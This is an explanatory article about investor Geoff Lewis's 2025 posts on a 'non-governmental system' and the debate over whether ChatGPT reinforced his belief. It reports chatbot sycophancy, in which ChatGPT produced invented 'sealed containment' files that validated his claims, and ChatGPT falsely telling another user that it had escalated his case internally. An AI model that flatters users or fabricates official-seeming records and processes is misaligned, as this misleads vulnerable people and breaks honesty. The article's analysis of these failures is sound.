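# Geoff Lewis's 2025 posts about a "non-governmental system" and the debate over ChatGPT and delusion

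## What Geoff Lewis posted and what followed

Geoff Lewis is a Canadian-born venture capitalist who founded the investment firm Bedrock and was an early backer of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July 2025 he posted a video and several messages on X about a hidden "non-governmental system" that he said had harmed more than 7,000 people and ended 12 lives. Some of the messages included screenshots of ChatGPT, which he presented as confirmation. Many people in the technology industry concluded that the chatbot had reinforced a false belief. Others thought there were too few posts to judge from, and a few wondered whether it was performance art. No diagnosis of Lewis is public.

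ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text, or prompt, a user supplies. Much of the training text comes from the web, including jokes, fan fiction and conspiracy theories, and a model can continue a prompt in any of those styles. The web fiction most relevant to the debate is the SCP Foundation, a collaborative site whose contributors write horror stories in the form of classified reports on "contained" anomalies. *The tech bros are making themselves sick*, from the internet-culture newsletter Garbage Day, gives as examples a tomato that hurls itself at anyone who tells a bad joke and a thing that nobody can describe because looking at it erases the memory. ChatGPT also has a memory feature, which carries details from a user's earlier conversations into new ones, so two people who type the same prompt can get quite different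 answers.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI had encountered it only months before. Tangermann recounts in *It Doesn't Take Much Conversation for ChatGPT to Suck Users Into Bizarre...* that the company rolled back an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after finding it "overly flattering or agreeable".

In psychiatry, a delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly against contrary evidence. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, which may include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thought. "AI psychosis" is an informal label, not a diagnosis, for psychosis or delusions that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. The label became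 popular in mid-2025, when news outlets began reporting such cases. Several psychiatrists object to it because "psychosis" is a broad term and most of these cases involve only delusions.

### Lewis and Bedrock

Lewis grew up in Calgary, took a commerce degree at Queen's University in Ontario and started out as a technology entrepreneur in 2009, according to Bedrock's biography of him, *Geoff Lewis*. He then became a partner at Founders Fund, the venture firm that Peter Thiel co-founded. He spent five years there, leading the first financing round in the ride-hailing company Lyft and then investing early in Wish, Nubank and Canva, according to Massinvestor's investor directory entry, *VC Bedrock Capital*. He has sat on the boards of Lyft, Nubank's parent company and the web-development firm Vercel.

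Bedrock opened in March 2018. According to Massinvestor, Lewis formed it with Eric Stromberg, a friend and business associate of eight years, but the firm's current biography mentions only Lewis. Bedrock's founding idea is the "narrative violation", a company that other investors undervalue because it does not fit the popular story about its field. The firm's anniversary letter, *"In Search of Narrative Violations," seven years on* (2025), restates the thesis as the belief that "extraordinary investment outcomes emerge from investing against prevailing narratives". Bedrock makes a small number of large investments. Besides OpenAI and Vercel, its core holdings include the payroll and software company Rippling, the camera company Flock Safety, the defence manufacturer Mach Industries, and Bitcoin. Bedrock says its assets under management grew from $127 million at launch to more than $2 billion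 in 2025.

The July posts drew the attention they did because of Bedrock's stake in OpenAI. *A Prominent OpenAI Investor Appears to Be Suffering a ChatGPT-Related Mental Health Crisis*, Wilkins's article on the technology news site Futurism, collected Lewis's statements about the stake. Lewis had claimed that Bedrock had taken part in every OpenAI financing since spring 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In November 2024 he wrote that he was "delighted to quadruple down", an investment that made OpenAI the largest position in Bedrock's third and fourth flagship funds. The size of the stake is not public. Wilkins estimated that the two funds, not their OpenAI shares alone, probably totaled hundreds of millions of dollars.

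Lewis was also a visible commentator on the industry. Bedrock's *News*, the firm's list of publications and appearances, includes a CNBC interview with him on 1 May 2025 about the economy, AI and the institutions that would survive volatility. He posted his video about the "non-governmental system" ten and a half weeks later.

### The order of the posts

Lewis posted the video on 15 July 2025 with the caption "It's time." It received over 3 million views within a week, according to *Geoff Lewis SCP Foundation Cyberpsychosis*, an entry in the meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme.

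The Daily Dot (2025), an online culture publication, embedded two further posts by Lewis, dated 16 July, in its coverage. In one, he answered people who had taken the video as a sign of breakdown: "The video wasn't a collapse. It was clarity". In the other, he addressed the system and advised it to "pause the distortion and algorithmic suppression now".

Sources conflict on when Lewis posted the screenshots. Know Your Meme dates the main set to 17 July, two days after the video, and counted more than 4 million views of it in five days. Tangermann, writing later in July, put the screenshots before the video but gave no date.

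The evidence leans towards 17 July as the date of the screenshots but does not settle it. Know Your Meme's entry is unfinished and open to contributions from readers, so it is weak evidence on its own. But it also dates two prominent replies from people in the industry to 17 July, one objecting to how Lewis used ChatGPT and the other describing the chatbot's output. Those replies fit screenshots that had just gone up, though the screenshots could have been up for several days. Tangermann's account gives some support to a sequence that ended on 16 July. He reported that Lewis had not posted since the day the alarm spread, and he quoted the "collapse" message as Lewis's stance at that point. Lewis shared more than one screenshot, and none of these accounts dates each of them. The most likely order is video, replies to critics, then screenshots, though some screenshots may have come earlier.

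### What Lewis said the system does

Lewis opened the video by calling it "a transmission, for the record". He said that over the previous eight years he had "walked through" something he did not create but became the main target of. He described the system as "not visible, but operational". According to Lewis, it works on people's reputations rather than regulating, attacking or banning them, and it "inverts signal until the person carrying it looks unstable".

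He said the system works in stages. It isolates a person, "mirrors" them and replaces them, until those around them begin to wonder whether the person is the problem. Then partners hesitate and institutions stop responding. Most of his examples come from an investor's working life, such as an unanswered email thread, a compliance check that drags on, or an announced pause in "diligence" (the checks an investor makes before committing money) with no follow-up. He also described acquaintances asking each other veiled questions, and people murmuring that he is brilliant but that something feels off.

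In the video, Lewis said that the system suppresses "recursion" and goes after people who are "recursive", and added that most listeners would not know the term. In mathematics and computing, recursion means defining or running something by reference to itself, as when a procedure calls itself on a smaller version of the same problem. Lewis applied the term to people, but its meaning in the video is unclear, and the passages that Wilkins transcribed contain no definition.

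Lewis said that a single individual originated the system, and that he himself was its original target and remained its "primary fixation". He said the system had "negatively impacted" over 7,000 lives through disrupted funds, damaged relationships, lost opportunities and what he called "recursive erasure". He said it had "extinguished" 12 more lives, that each of those deaths was preventable, and that he had traced the pattern behind each. In the published passages, he does not name the individual or any of the 12, or explain how he arrived at either number.

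Twelve deaths could be checked against names, dates and places, and investors in a disrupted fund could describe what happened. The claim about reputation is much harder to test, because Lewis treats a friend's worry or a partner's hesitation as an effect of the system. He applied the same reasoning to his critics on 16 July, when he wrote that people who could not control the message had called it "insanity, drugs, or delusion" and added, "That's always been the move."

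Lewis also wrote that he had all the "receipts", slang for documentary proof. In his second post that day, he said that he had no current plans to release them and that they were safe in several places. No evidence for the system has appeared in public since. The only supporting material he shared was text generated by ChatGPT.

### The part he gave to ChatGPT

Lewis made his fullest statement about the chatbot in the caption to the main set of screenshots. He introduced himself as one of OpenAI's earliest backers and said he had long used GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, in pursuit of truth. "Over years, I mapped the Non-Governmental System," he wrote. He said that over months GPT "independently recognized and sealed the pattern", and that "It now lives at the root of the model." The screenshots showed ChatGPT answering his prompts with what looked like sealed case files, in a style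 that readers soon traced to the SCP Foundation.

In that caption, Lewis claimed that he had worked out the system himself over a period of years and that the model later came to it independently. Press accounts have tended to blur this sequence. Tangermann wrote that Lewis had supposedly uncovered the system using ChatGPT, as did Wilkins in a second Futurism article, *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned That AI Use Is Leading to Psychotic Episodes*. According to Garbage Day, ChatGPT alerted him to it. None of the passages Wilkins transcribed from the video mentions ChatGPT. Eight years before July 2025 was 2017, about five years before OpenAI released the chatbot.

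ChatGPT's role depends partly on whether it gave Lewis the idea of a system or endorsed an idea he already had. The dates in his posts do not settle this, because they do not show when he first thought of these events as the work of a system. He was describing in 2025 what he believed had been going on since 2017, and people often reinterpret old events in light of later beliefs.

Lewis's appeal to ChatGPT depends on the word "independently". The model's answer would be a second opinion of sorts if it had found the same pattern without any lead from him, but closer to a repetition of his ideas if it was building on his prompts and earlier conversations. He evidently expected other people to get the same result. Above another screenshot, he wrote that readers need not take GPT's word for it: "you're welcome to prompt it yourself".

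### After the posts

Lewis did not reply to Futurism's request for comment, and Wilkins reported the same in the second article. The Daily Dot wrote that he had "refused" to respond to requests for clarification, which is stronger than anything Futurism reported. OpenAI answered Futurism's questions about Lewis by pointing to an earlier general statement, which said that people were forming bonds with ChatGPT and that the company had to approach such interactions with care.

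Tangermann reported that Lewis had stopped posting. The report appeared in the same month as the video, so the silence it describes had lasted about two weeks at most.

On 18 September 2025, Bedrock (2025) announced that Michael Liftik would join as Chief Legal & Governance Officer and open an office for the firm in Washington. Liftik had spent nearly a decade at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where he was deputy chief of staff to its chair, Mary Jo White, and then eight years at the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The announcement does not mention Lewis's July posts. It quotes Lewis, as founder and managing partner, calling Liftik "a world-class legal thinker and structural strategist" and saying that the firm was building for the long term.

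Three weeks later, on 9 October, the firm issued a quarterly memo on trust in financial markets, Bedrock's *After Performance* (2025), which bears only the firm's name. Bedrock argued that for more than a decade markets "ran on theater as much as truth", and that persuasive stories have now become so easy to produce that they no longer persuade. It advised investors to look instead at "posture", meaning how people conduct themselves under pressure when nobody is watching. Bedrock wrote that its "narrative violations" approach had served it well, but that it now also asked whether a founder, product and company hold together in a way that nobody could fake. It also predicted a "macro break" without giving a date or a mechanism. The memo does not mention the video, the non-governmental system or ChatGPT.

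On 25 November, Liftik (2025) published *Structural Alignment*, a short essay on governance. He wrote that Bedrock's management company has no outside owners and that this leaves the firm free to decide without interference. He called the larger ideal "institutional sovereignty", a phrase Bedrock had used as the title of a post on 14 May, two months before the video.

Lewis has kept his position. F4 Fund's *Bedrock*, an investor directory last updated on 1 September 2026, lists him as founder and managing partner. It also still lists Liftik, and it puts the firm's assets at about $3 billion. Neither Lewis nor Bedrock is known to have made any later statement about the July posts.

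## The case that ChatGPT reinforced a false belief

Max Spero, the chief executive of an AI company, responded to Lewis's posts with an early version of the explanation that many of Lewis's peers adopted. In a 17 July post, which Know Your Meme reproduces, Spero called the episode the first case of "AI-induced psychosis" in a well-respected and high-achieving person. He added that ChatGPT had begun producing "SCP-style roleplay" and that its memory seemed to be helping to sustain it. Austen Allred, who founded the AI training program Gauntlet AI, also responded to the posts, telling Lewis the same day that models like ChatGPT are prone to finding "connections to things that are not real".

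The full explanation has three steps. First, Lewis's wording led ChatGPT to write fiction in the form of an official record. Second, memory and training on user approval kept the fiction going. Third, Lewis took it as confirmation, and his belief grew firmer. The screenshots bear directly on the first step. Evidence for the other two comes mostly from how ChatGPT works in general, because no outside party has published Lewis's full conversations or confirmed which model and settings he used.

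### The prompt and the "Mirrorthread" file

The best-known prompt is only two sentences long, but it fixes most of what the answer will look like:

- "Return the logged containment entry" presupposes that a log exists and that ChatGPT can look things up in it. Asking whether there was any such record would have left room for a no.
- "involving a non-institutional semantic actor" supplies the subject of the entry. The phrase has no settled meaning, so the model has to invent one.
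- "whose recursive outputs triggered model-archived feedback protocols" supplies a plot, in which something set off an alarm and the model stored the result. The piled-up technical nouns also set a bureaucratic style.
- "Confirm sealed classification" asks ChatGPT to agree that the entry is secret, which would also explain why nobody else has seen it.
- "exclude interpretive pathology" is the most obscure part. It most likely tells ChatGPT not to treat the material as a sign of illness, which rules out one explanation before the answer begins.

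ChatGPT answered with a form. In Wilkins's transcription, the form has the entry number RZ-43.112-KAPPA, a blacked-out access level and the words "Sealed Classification Confirmed", and it gives the actor the codename "Mirrorthread". Much of it repeats the prompt. It lists the actor's type as "non-institutional semantic actor", a phrase from the prompt, and confirms the classification as the prompt requested. The entry number and codename are new, but an outsider could not check either.

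The screenshots also conflict about what Mirrorthread is. The form describes a "non-physical entity". In another screenshot, quoted by the forum user corbin, Mirrorthread is the identity given to Lewis himself after he "initiated a recursion through GPT-4o". This contradiction is easy to explain if ChatGPT was composing each answer afresh, though real archives contain contradictions too.

Corbin also quotes the phrase "twelve confirmed deaths", apparently from the screenshots, and Lewis gives the same number in the video. The published material does not show whether ChatGPT was repeating Lewis's figure or produced it first, which would mean that ChatGPT supplied one of his most serious claims.

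### Why the answer resembles SCP fiction

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to how likely it is to follow the text so far. After a request for a "containment entry" with a "sealed classification", a numbered file with an access level is a likely continuation. Each line the model writes becomes part of the text it is continuing, so an answer that begins in this format is likely to stay in it.

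In a post that Wilkins quotes, Jeremy Howard, a digital fellow at Stanford, wrote that when training data contains a lot of text in one style, a prompt in a similar style will bring out a response in that style. He applied this to the SCP Foundation wiki, which he said was more than 30 million words long, about 30 times the length of the Harry Potter series. Lewis, he wrote, had "happened across certain words and phrases" that led ChatGPT to draw on it.

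The likeness is clear in a real SCP entry, the file on SCP-079, which Know Your Meme reproduces. The file has a clearance level, an item number, "special containment procedures" and blacked-out passages. It describes a 1978 home computer that has become sentient and that the Foundation keeps in a double-locked room, away from any phone line. The wiki therefore offers a model for files about dangerous machine intelligence, as well as for secret files in general.

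The resemblance to SCP fiction is clear, but its cause has to be inferred. OpenAI has not published a full list of GPT-4o's training text, and corporate and military documents share some of these conventions. Still, the combination of containment measures, codenames and a non-physical entity strongly suggests that the source was SCP fiction or its imitators.

Sam Hughes, who writes SCP stories under the name qntm, thought ChatGPT's imitation of them was poor. In a blog post titled *ChatSCP*, Hughes wrote that horror does not need "an avalanche of grandiose words and codenames and protocols". Hughes considered "Mirrorthread" a bad codename because "mirror" and "thread" suggest so many unrelated things that the combination means nothing. Jargon of this sort "is a spice", in Hughes's view, and ChatGPT had tried to make a whole dish of it. SCP-079, by contrast, is a particular computer in a particular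 room. Hughes's criticism is consistent with a model reproducing the style of a genre without a coherent story.

Hughes's criticism also weakens one part of Howard's account, which is that the output gripped Lewis because SCP authors write to be compelling. If the output was as overwritten as Hughes found it, it probably appealed to Lewis for another reason. One obvious possibility is that the files were about him.

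### Mistaking a simulated document for a real one

The output could confirm Lewis's belief only if he took it as more than a story. Pressman (2025) argues in *On "ChatGPT Psychosis" and LLM Sycophancy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that many users cannot tell a real function of ChatGPT from an imitation of one. A model without web access may respond to a search request by writing something that looks like a search, including a link that doesn't work. One user told Pressman that OpenAI had removed a feature that gave a confidence score for each claim. No such feature had ever existed, and the model had probably made up the scores. Pressman presumes that the intricate formatting of the SCP-style text persuaded Lewis in a similar way.

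The same thing happened in a case with a full transcript. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyzes more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks realized what had happened and wanted to report it to OpenAI, ChatGPT said it would "escalate this conversation internally". It also told him that his language of distress had triggered a critical moderation flag inside the company. Adler calls these false promises. Lewis's "feedback protocols" also look like an internal OpenAI process that ChatGPT made up.

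People may also give a chatbot's words more authority than a friend's. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* argues that some users regard AI as an official source, partly because science fiction has taught them to expect perfect rationality from computers. They can be slow to notice when it stops behaving like one.

### How memory could carry the theme forward

ChatGPT had two kinds of memory by July 2025. One consists of saved notes about the user. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the other, which OpenAI introduced for paying users on 10 April, lets the program draw on all of a user's past chats. A lighter version began reaching free users on 3 June, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024, later updated).

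When Garbage Day's writer asked ChatGPT for a palm reading, the fortune included material from "therapy sessions" the writer had held with it earlier in the year. The newsletter suggests that a user who did not know ChatGPT could draw on past conversations might think it was reading their mind.

Pressman thinks memory is part of the reason ChatGPT in particular turns up in so many of these cases. If a model has no memory, a user can escape a strange exchange by starting a new conversation, but memory can carry the strange framing into later conversations.

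If this happened to Lewis, it could explain two of his claims. A new chat that brought up the system before he mentioned it could look like independent recognition. A theme that came up in every chat could also seem to be "at the root of the model" when it was only in his account. Spero similarly wrote that Lewis did not seem to understand ChatGPT's memory and believed that anyone could reproduce his results.

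The one piece of direct evidence is the warning "saved memory full", which Corbin noticed in one of the eight screenshots. It suggests that Lewis's account had reached its limit for saved notes, but nobody outside knows what the notes contained. Memory may not be the only source of repetition. A reader commented under Pressman's post that GPT-4o tends toward certain themes, including recursion, even in chats with no history.

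### Training on approval

After its initial training on text, a ChatGPT model goes through reinforcement learning. OpenAI has the model write responses to prompts, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. People tend to like agreement, so giving heavy weight to what users like can teach a model to agree.

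The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented example. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

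OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic GPT‑4o update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went with the positive results. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

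Pressman thinks this is a structural problem with training on human ratings, and that a rollback does not fix it. Users can only rate what they can judge at the time, so training does not penalize advice that pleases someone today but alienates their friends over the next few months. Pressman also found the restored version of GPT-4o far too flattering.

The April update cannot explain much of Lewis's experience by itself. It was fully live for only a few days, eleven weeks before the video, whereas he wrote that GPT had recognized the pattern "over months". The update still matters because OpenAI's own account supports the general mechanism. OpenAI also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

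The Mirrorthread file can also be explained without much sycophancy. Lewis asked for a file and got one, and a model not especially prone to flattery might have done the same. Sycophancy would have mattered more in the earlier months of conversation, when a less agreeable program might have questioned the premise, but no outsider has seen those conversations.

### The informal replications

Several people tried to find out how Lewis had gotten the responses in his screenshots. Tangermann describes the most informative attempt, by an X user called David RSD, who began by asking ChatGPT what was archived under RZ-43.112-KAPPA. ChatGPT replied that there was no publicly known or documented archive with that designation. It said the code resembled names used for internal projects, military intelligence or fiction, and suggested the document might be an internet hoax or "creepypasta" (a horror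 story circulated online).

David RSD then pasted in several of Lewis's posts and one of his prompts. A few queries later, ChatGPT was producing its own records. In one, it traced the threat to a "Non-Institutional Semantic Actor (NISA)" and declared the entry sealed under the "Model Integrity Safeguard Act", a law that does not appear to exist. It also warned that attempts to replicate the original would trigger "automatic nullification and observer logging". When David RSD became skeptical, ChatGPT changed course again and called the material "a generated hypothetical reconstruction", comparing it to worldbuilding and storytelling.

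The first answer counts against Lewis's claim that the pattern exists in the model. If ChatGPT held a record under that code, a direct question should have had some chance of finding it, but the records appeared only after Lewis's language was in the conversation.

The last answer reads like a confession, but it deserves no more trust than the one before, because David RSD's doubts shaped it just as Lewis's posts had shaped the sealed records. The session shows how far the answers moved with the user's framing. Tangermann adds that a person with a delusion would be unlikely to ask the skeptical questions that led ChatGPT to change its answer.

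Futurism ran its own test and easily got similar "containment logs". They described Mirrorthread as a "semi-autonomous linguistic construct" and quoted an analyst, whose name was redacted, as saying that it "never quite stops talking back". Lewis's screenshots contain two other descriptions of Mirrorthread.

Both tests have limits. Tangermann does not report which model the testers used, whether memory was on or how many attempts they made. Both tests also used Lewis's vocabulary, so they show that his words readily produce this kind of text, but not where he got them. He may have written them himself, or picked up some of them from earlier ChatGPT answers.

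### What the screenshots could confirm

A matching answer from another user's ChatGPT would support Lewis's claim only if that answer is more likely when the system exists than when it does not.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the non-governmental system exists. Suppose also that, if it does exist, ChatGPT would answer Lewis's prompt with a sealed record 90% of the time. ChatGPT also writes such records about things that seem to be made up, like the Model Integrity Safeguard Act, so let the probability be 90% if the system does not exist. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and Bayes' rule gives the reader's new estimate:

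(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.9) = 0.01

The reader still gives the system a 1% chance of being real. More screenshots of the same kind, or a thousand strangers getting the same result, would neither raise nor lower that estimate, because each one multiplies the odds by 1.

If the record had been ten times as likely with the system as without it (0.9 against 0.09), the same reader would have moved from 1% to about 9%. That would have required ChatGPT to produce something that Lewis had not supplied and that others could verify, such as the name of one of the 12 people. The published excerpts contain nothing like this.

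### From the text to the belief

The last step in the argument, that ChatGPT's answers strengthened Lewis's belief, is the hardest to establish. Cyril Zakka, a medical doctor who works at the AI company Hugging Face, compared the process to folie à deux, an older psychiatric term for a shared delusion that one person takes from another. Zakka, who noted that he was not a psychiatrist, described the chatbot as the second person, adopting the user's belief and reflecting it back. The psychiatrist Matthew Williams, quoted in Garbage Day, wrote that paranoia often incorporates the technology of its time, but that "this tech talks back" and may be fueling the paranoia.

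In Zakka's account, the belief starts with the user. Howard gave ChatGPT a larger role, describing a "self-reinforcing feedback loop" in which Lewis's words led ChatGPT to produce SCP-style text, which "triggered Geoff in turn". Lewis said he had mapped the system over years before GPT recognized it, which fits Zakka's account better, though both accounts could be true at different stages.

The comparison with folie à deux fails when applied to treatment. Zakka noted that the second person's belief often fades once the two are separated. Here the second party is ChatGPT, so separation might remove the theme from its replies but leave the user as convinced as before.

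Lewis published ChatGPT's answers as support for his claims, which shows that he gave them weight. His posts do not show how certain he was beforehand, so any increase in his certainty is an inference. Evidence from other users makes this inference more plausible. For example, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reported on a study of delusional users' chats, where chatbots frequently reinforced delusional beliefs.

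### Who is vulnerable, and who is responsible

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote that Lewis had been "eaten by ChatGPT". He granted that Lewis was probably unusually susceptible for the manager of a $2 billion fund, but still called the case "a small iota of bad news" about how strong the effect could be, because it contradicted the idea that only low-status people were at risk. One case is weak evidence of how widespread the problem is, but if the common explanation is right, it shows that success and a stake in OpenAI don't guarantee protection.

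Others put the responsibility on OpenAI. Jackson Doherty, a software engineer at TipLink, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "fix your model to stop driving people insane". Wilson Hobbs, the founding engineer of the tax startup Rivet, worried about the thousands of less prominent people "whose thought loops are being reinforced". He argued that people who need to raise money have reasons to want falsehoods to be true. Wilkins connects this to the pressure on AI companies to show investors high engagement, and notes that Lewis was one of those investors.

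The April rollback supports part of this argument. OpenAI chose the reward signals, released the update despite its testers' doubts, and reversed it in about a day. It also accepted that interpreting user feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". The rollback is weaker evidence about motive, because OpenAI said it had failed to catch the sycophancy, and it withdrew a model that its test users had liked.

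OpenAI did not accept responsibility for what happened to Lewis. But it said in a statement it was sending to news outlets that July, which Tangermann quotes, that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT "might unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior". That is close to Zakka's account, in which the trouble begins with the user and the chatbot makes it worse.

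## The case for doubting that explanation

The common explanation rests on three assumptions, each open to doubt: that Lewis meant what he posted, that ChatGPT affected what he believed, and that his case belongs to a larger pattern. Many who adopted it also assumed that strangers could recognize a mental health crisis from a video and a few posts, which can also be doubted.

### Whether the posts were a performance

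Jason Calacanis and Alex Wilhelm, who host the podcast This Week in Startups, were among the first to ask whether Lewis was serious. They discussed his video in the 17 July episode, *Thinking Machines' RECORD seed round, VC Geoff Lewis, and MORE* (2025). Calacanis said people were trying to work out whether Lewis was "doing performance art" or "going through an episode", and added, "I can't tell." Wilhelm hoped that, if it was not performance art, the people around Lewis would take him somewhere he could get help. Lewis had been a guest on an earlier episode, where the topics included defense investing and whether AI is evil.

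The episode came out on the day that Know Your Meme gives for the main screenshots, so the hosts may not have seen them.

There is a reasonable case that Lewis was performing. He built his firm's identity on "narrative violations", and the video sounds like a prepared text. Garbage Day thought he was reading a script that ChatGPT had written. The screenshots can't settle the matter. Tangermann found that ChatGPT writes conspiratorial files with little prompting, so a hoaxer would get much the same files as a believer. If Lewis was performing, ChatGPT still wrote fiction on request, but he had no belief for it to reinforce.

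Lewis answered in a follow-up post, which The Daily Dot quotes, that "the system I named is real". This is weak evidence, since a performer staying in character would write the same thing. Stronger evidence is that no reveal is known more than a year later, when hoaxes and art projects usually have one. The posts would also have been a risky stunt for someone who manages other people's money, because Lewis alleged 12 deaths and described partners backing away from him.

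Lewis therefore seems more likely to have been sincere than performing, though no outsider can be sure. Even if he was sincere, the question of his health remains open, because people believe false things for many ordinary reasons.

### Whether the belief came first

Lewis dated the system to about 2017, roughly five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. None of the earlier GPT models was available in 2017 either.

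The blogger Andy Masley made a general version of this argument five weeks before Lewis's video. In *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense when you look*, Masley (2025) responded to a news report that people's trouble had started when they discussed mysticism or conspiracy theories with a chatbot. He argued that it had instead started when they became interested in those subjects, and that a mental health episode had often led them to type the first prompt.

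An example in Astral Codex Ten shows how easily an outsider could think a chatbot caused a belief that someone already held. The newsletter's author has a relative, a retired businessman with no signs of mental illness, who rejects the usual theory of evolution and has his own version based on quantum mechanics. After a quiet spell of some years, he is working on it again, apparently with the help of language models. The author writes that anyone who knew the relative less well would think a chatbot had given him the theory. Nearly everyone who commented on Lewis knew him less well than the author knows this relative, so they could have made the same mistake.

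John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specializes in treating psychosis, describes a more serious case in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026). A person developing schizophrenia becomes suspicious and decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness, because the chatbot is only what the delusion is about.

The best reply is that a chatbot can make a belief worse without having started it. Torous and two colleagues distinguish four roles that a chatbot can play:

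- A catalyst triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness.
- An amplifier worsens symptoms in someone with a documented history.
- A co-author helps develop a story that encourages the user to take risks.
- An object is the thing the delusion is about.

Torous thinks catalysts are very rare and the other roles more common. Halassa, in *AI Psychosis?*, also objects to headlines about chatbots "causing" psychosis and proposes that chatbots amplify patterns of thought instead. The timing argument is therefore a good objection to Max Spero's phrase "AI-induced psychosis", but it does little to weaken Cyril Zakka's account, in which the belief began with the user and the chatbot reflected it back.

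The 2017 date also rests on Lewis's own recollection, and he may have come to see those events as the work of one system only later, perhaps while using ChatGPT. In the video, he said he hadn't known what "recursion" meant until he started his "walk", according to Wilkins's transcription. If the walk began in 2017, he learned the word long before ChatGPT. But a reader of Pressman's post said recursion is also a favorite theme of GPT-4o, so Lewis may have picked up the word from the chatbot and applied it to earlier years. An email or note from before November 2022 that mentioned the system would largely settle this, but none is public.

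### Coincidence and moral panic

ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users in 2025. Some would have had a psychotic episode that year whatever software they used, and many of those people would have talked to ChatGPT during the episode. Their families would then have found long, strange conversations with the chatbot even if it had no effect on the illness.

Masley tried to put numbers on this for one kind of belief, that a chatbot is God:

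- About 24 million people have schizophrenia and 40 million have bipolar disorder. Using published rates of religious delusions in each group, Masley estimated that 12 to 18 million people are especially prone to them.
- The higher figure is 1 in 444 of the world's 8 billion people.
- If chatbot users are typical, about 2.25 million of the billion people who use chatbots each week are prone to religious delusions.
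- Masley assumed, from a newsletter headline about "tens of thousands" of believers, that 10,000 users think a chatbot is God. That is 1 in 100,000.

On these figures, vulnerable users outnumber believers by 225 to 1, so Masley does not find the reports surprising. Masley also says the inputs are very rough guesses.

The calculation shows that coincidence could account for the reports, but it would have shown the same for almost any number of them. Even a million believers, a hundred times as many as Masley assumed, would fit inside a pool of 2.25 million. That pool would also include people whom a chatbot had made much worse. A real test would compare heavy chatbot users with similar people who don't use chatbots, and see whether delusions start or worsen more often among the heavy users.

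Masley also attributed the surge of stories in April and May 2025 to growth in ChatGPT's user base, which he said had roughly doubled around then. That may be part of the reason. But the extended memory and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o also date from that April, so a change in the product could explain the surge about as well.

Critics who call the coverage a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the danger, add that the press has an incentive to run these stories because readers like frightening tales about new technology. A chatbot that helps someone through a bad night rarely makes the news. Torous warns that press reports may leave out medical context such as a family history of schizophrenia, and that any case involving AI now gets the "AI psychosis" label. After reading about the phenomenon, Torous expected a wave of patients, but it never came. Lewis's case became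 famous because he was a prominent investor in OpenAI, so it is almost no evidence of how common such cases are.

The alarm could still be right despite the poor data. Stuff (2026) grants that there is no reliable estimate of how often chatbots cause harm, but points out that medicine often gets its first warnings from scattered case reports. For example, reports of birth defects in babies whose mothers had taken the drug thalidomide came before the formal studies that confirmed the link. The comparison is fair but limited, because people remember thalidomide as a warning that proved right, and many other early warnings were never confirmed.

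A better reply is that coincidence can explain why a person in crisis was using ChatGPT, but not what ChatGPT wrote. According to Know Your Meme, it told Lewis that he had set off "a sealed internal containment event". Masley compares chatbots to YouTube, which has over a billion weekly users, some of whom will inevitably think God is speaking to them through the recommended videos. But YouTube videos don't respond to what a viewer says. Torous notes that a psychiatrist can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, whereas "AI really does talk to you". A case can also involve both coincidence and reinforcement. The clinical case report *You're Not Crazy* treats existing risk factors as relevant to AI-associated psychosis and also identifies chatbot sycophancy as a red flag.

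Masley answers that it takes far more effort to argue ChatGPT into a crazy position than to find the same position on Google, and gives the example of trying to make it say that 9/11 was an inside job. That is an unusually hard case because the training text is full of rebuttals. There is no such literature on the "non-institutional semantic actor", and the X user David RSD got ChatGPT to write sealed records about one within a few queries. Masley did get ChatGPT to say that it was God, and thinks adults should be free to ask for fiction like that. But Masley knew it was fiction, and according to the common explanation, Lewis did not realize that ChatGPT was giving him fiction.

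Still, the text endorsing his claims is evidence of how ChatGPT behaved, and only indirect evidence of its effect. Someone who was already certain might have stayed as certain without it.

### Diagnosing a stranger from a few posts

American psychiatrists have a rule, known as the Goldwater Rule, about commenting on people they have never met. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office. Of the 2,417 who responded, 1,189 said he was not, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule* (2017). Goldwater sued the magazine for defamation and won what IBTimes UK's *Can Doctors Diagnose Donald Trump From Video Clips?* (2026) calls a "$75,000 libel case".

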